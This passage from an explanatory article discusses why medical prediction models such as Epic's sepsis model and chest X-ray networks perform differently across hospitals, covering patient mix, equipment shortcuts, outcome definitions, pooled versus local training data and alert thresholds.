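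Combining data from different hospitals isn't always a mistake. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals did better at Indiana than the other two, although with so few cases that could be luck. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this on four collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnoses. In 43% of the combinations, adding a second hospital's images lowered accuracy on the group of patients the model handled worst, even though the larger training set was more like the test. Balancing the data sometimes removed the false cue, but it didn't always improve performance.

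### Patients, equipment, definitions and clinical practice

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the drop may have several causes, and comparing two AUCs alone can't separate them. Some studies have varied one factor at a time, or nearly so.

Differences between patients can change the AUC even if the model scores each patient the same way as before. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group in the Boston area. The overall AUC was 0.89, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and it is easier to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained wrist than above another seriously ill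 person. This may partly explain why the model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where half the encounters lasted less than about five hours. The earlier version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

A model that one hospital trains for its own use can also learn shortcuts, because equipment can differ within a single building. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A network distinguished the two departments' images every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could have used the differences between the images as a shortcut for predicting it.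 Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

The definition of the outcome can matter as much as the hospital. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores with three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. This 0.09 spread, with no change of hospital, is nearly as wide as the 0.10 spread between the four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. Definitions also affected the X-ray study. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which probably accounts for some of the 34.2%. Training a network on more images labelled this way would only teach it to reproduce the same labels.

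Clinical practice affects both the model's inputs and the answers counted as correct. When doctors suspect sepsis, they often order a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill people. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first lactate test was ordered, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Their definition of sepsis for this comparison requires doctors to have suspected an infection and acted on it, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as not having it.

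External validation can miss this kind of dependence. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, it might pass external validation and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients haven't been treated yet.

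### Local records compared with outside records

A model trained on cases from many hospitals can predict better than models trained at single hospitals, even though hospitals differ in many ways. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for predicting kidney injury after heart surgery, using 43,926 training cases from 23 hospitals, an average of about 1,900 per hospital. On later patients, models trained at a single hospital had an AUC of 0.770, and a model trained on all the hospitals' cases had 0.856.

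This advantage could not have come entirely from the pooled model recognising which hospitals had more kidney injury, because the hospital's own model was never the best choice when the researchers compared the models within each of the 23 hospitals. Five hospitals had too few cases to train their own model. The pooled model also scored 0.882 on 4,108 patients from four hospitals whose data were not used to train it.

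This is good evidence that more data can help even when it comes from elsewhere, but the conditions were favourable. All the hospitals performed heart surgery, nearly all the cases came from academic hospitals, and the most useful input was a blood test for creatinine, which doctors also use to diagnose kidney injury. The meaning of that test presumably changes little between hospitals. The largest hospitals gained only slightly, and Cao and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where a single hospital can collect far more cases. Data from four hospitals was enough for about half of the total improvement, so the first few hospitals contributed much more than the later ones.

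The comparison was also between local data alone and local data combined with everyone else's, so it doesn't show whether a hospital should use an outside model as it is or adapt it. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) studied adaptation in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*. A foundation model is trained broadly so that others can adapt it to many tasks. They moved one for health records to a children's hospital in Toronto and to MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American records, and tested it on eight prediction tasks. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the model was first given further general training on local records. It then needed fewer than 1% of the local examples to match a conventional model trained on all of them. That 1% counts only examples prepared for the particular task, not the other local records used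 in the general training. So a small set of relevant examples was enough, but only because the model already had broad outside experience and some training on local records.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Generalist foundation models are not clinical enough* describes Lang1-1B, a small model specialised for hospital work. Without task-specific training, both specialised and general models did badly on four of five hospital prediction tasks. After task-specific training, Lang1-1B beat general models up to 70 times its size, and it also transferred well to another health system. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, researchers adapted a general language model to list patients' other illnesses from notes written at a sleep clinic in Bern. When they tested it on 250 hospital summaries from MIMIC-IV without further training, its score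 fell only from 0.92 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some sepsis models have also performed well at new hospitals. Duke University built one called Sepsis Watch, and researchers later tested it on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, reports that the model performed strongly across health systems but that such results are uncommon.

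Models that work as expected at new hospitals may be more common than journals suggest. Epic told researchers in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its prediction model, but only a few of them have published results. A widely used product that fails makes a more striking paper than one that works, which would make failures look more common than they are. On the other hand, developers have reasons to publish their successes and not their failures. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, so the published studies show that large drops in performance happen but not how often.

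Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 of its own encounters to train Epic's second version, which is hardly a small local sample. Setting an alert threshold takes far fewer. Suppose a hospital wants alerts to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, and chooses the threshold from k past cases. The share it will really catch has a standard error of about

√(0.6 × 0.4 / k)

which is 4.9 percentage points for 100 cases. The hospital would probably end up within 10 points of its target. At Michigan's sepsis rate, 100 cases would come from about 2,400 encounters, or 1% of what Mass General Brigham used. Without this step, a hospital might borrow a threshold that doesn't suit its patients: Emory's threshold of 37, applied at Michigan, would have caught fewer than the 60% of cases that Michigan caught with a threshold of 14. But a new threshold leaves the order of the scores as it was. If the model ranks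 a hospital's cancer patients badly, the hospital needs a better model, and 2,400 encounters may contain very few cancer patients with sepsis from whom it could learn.
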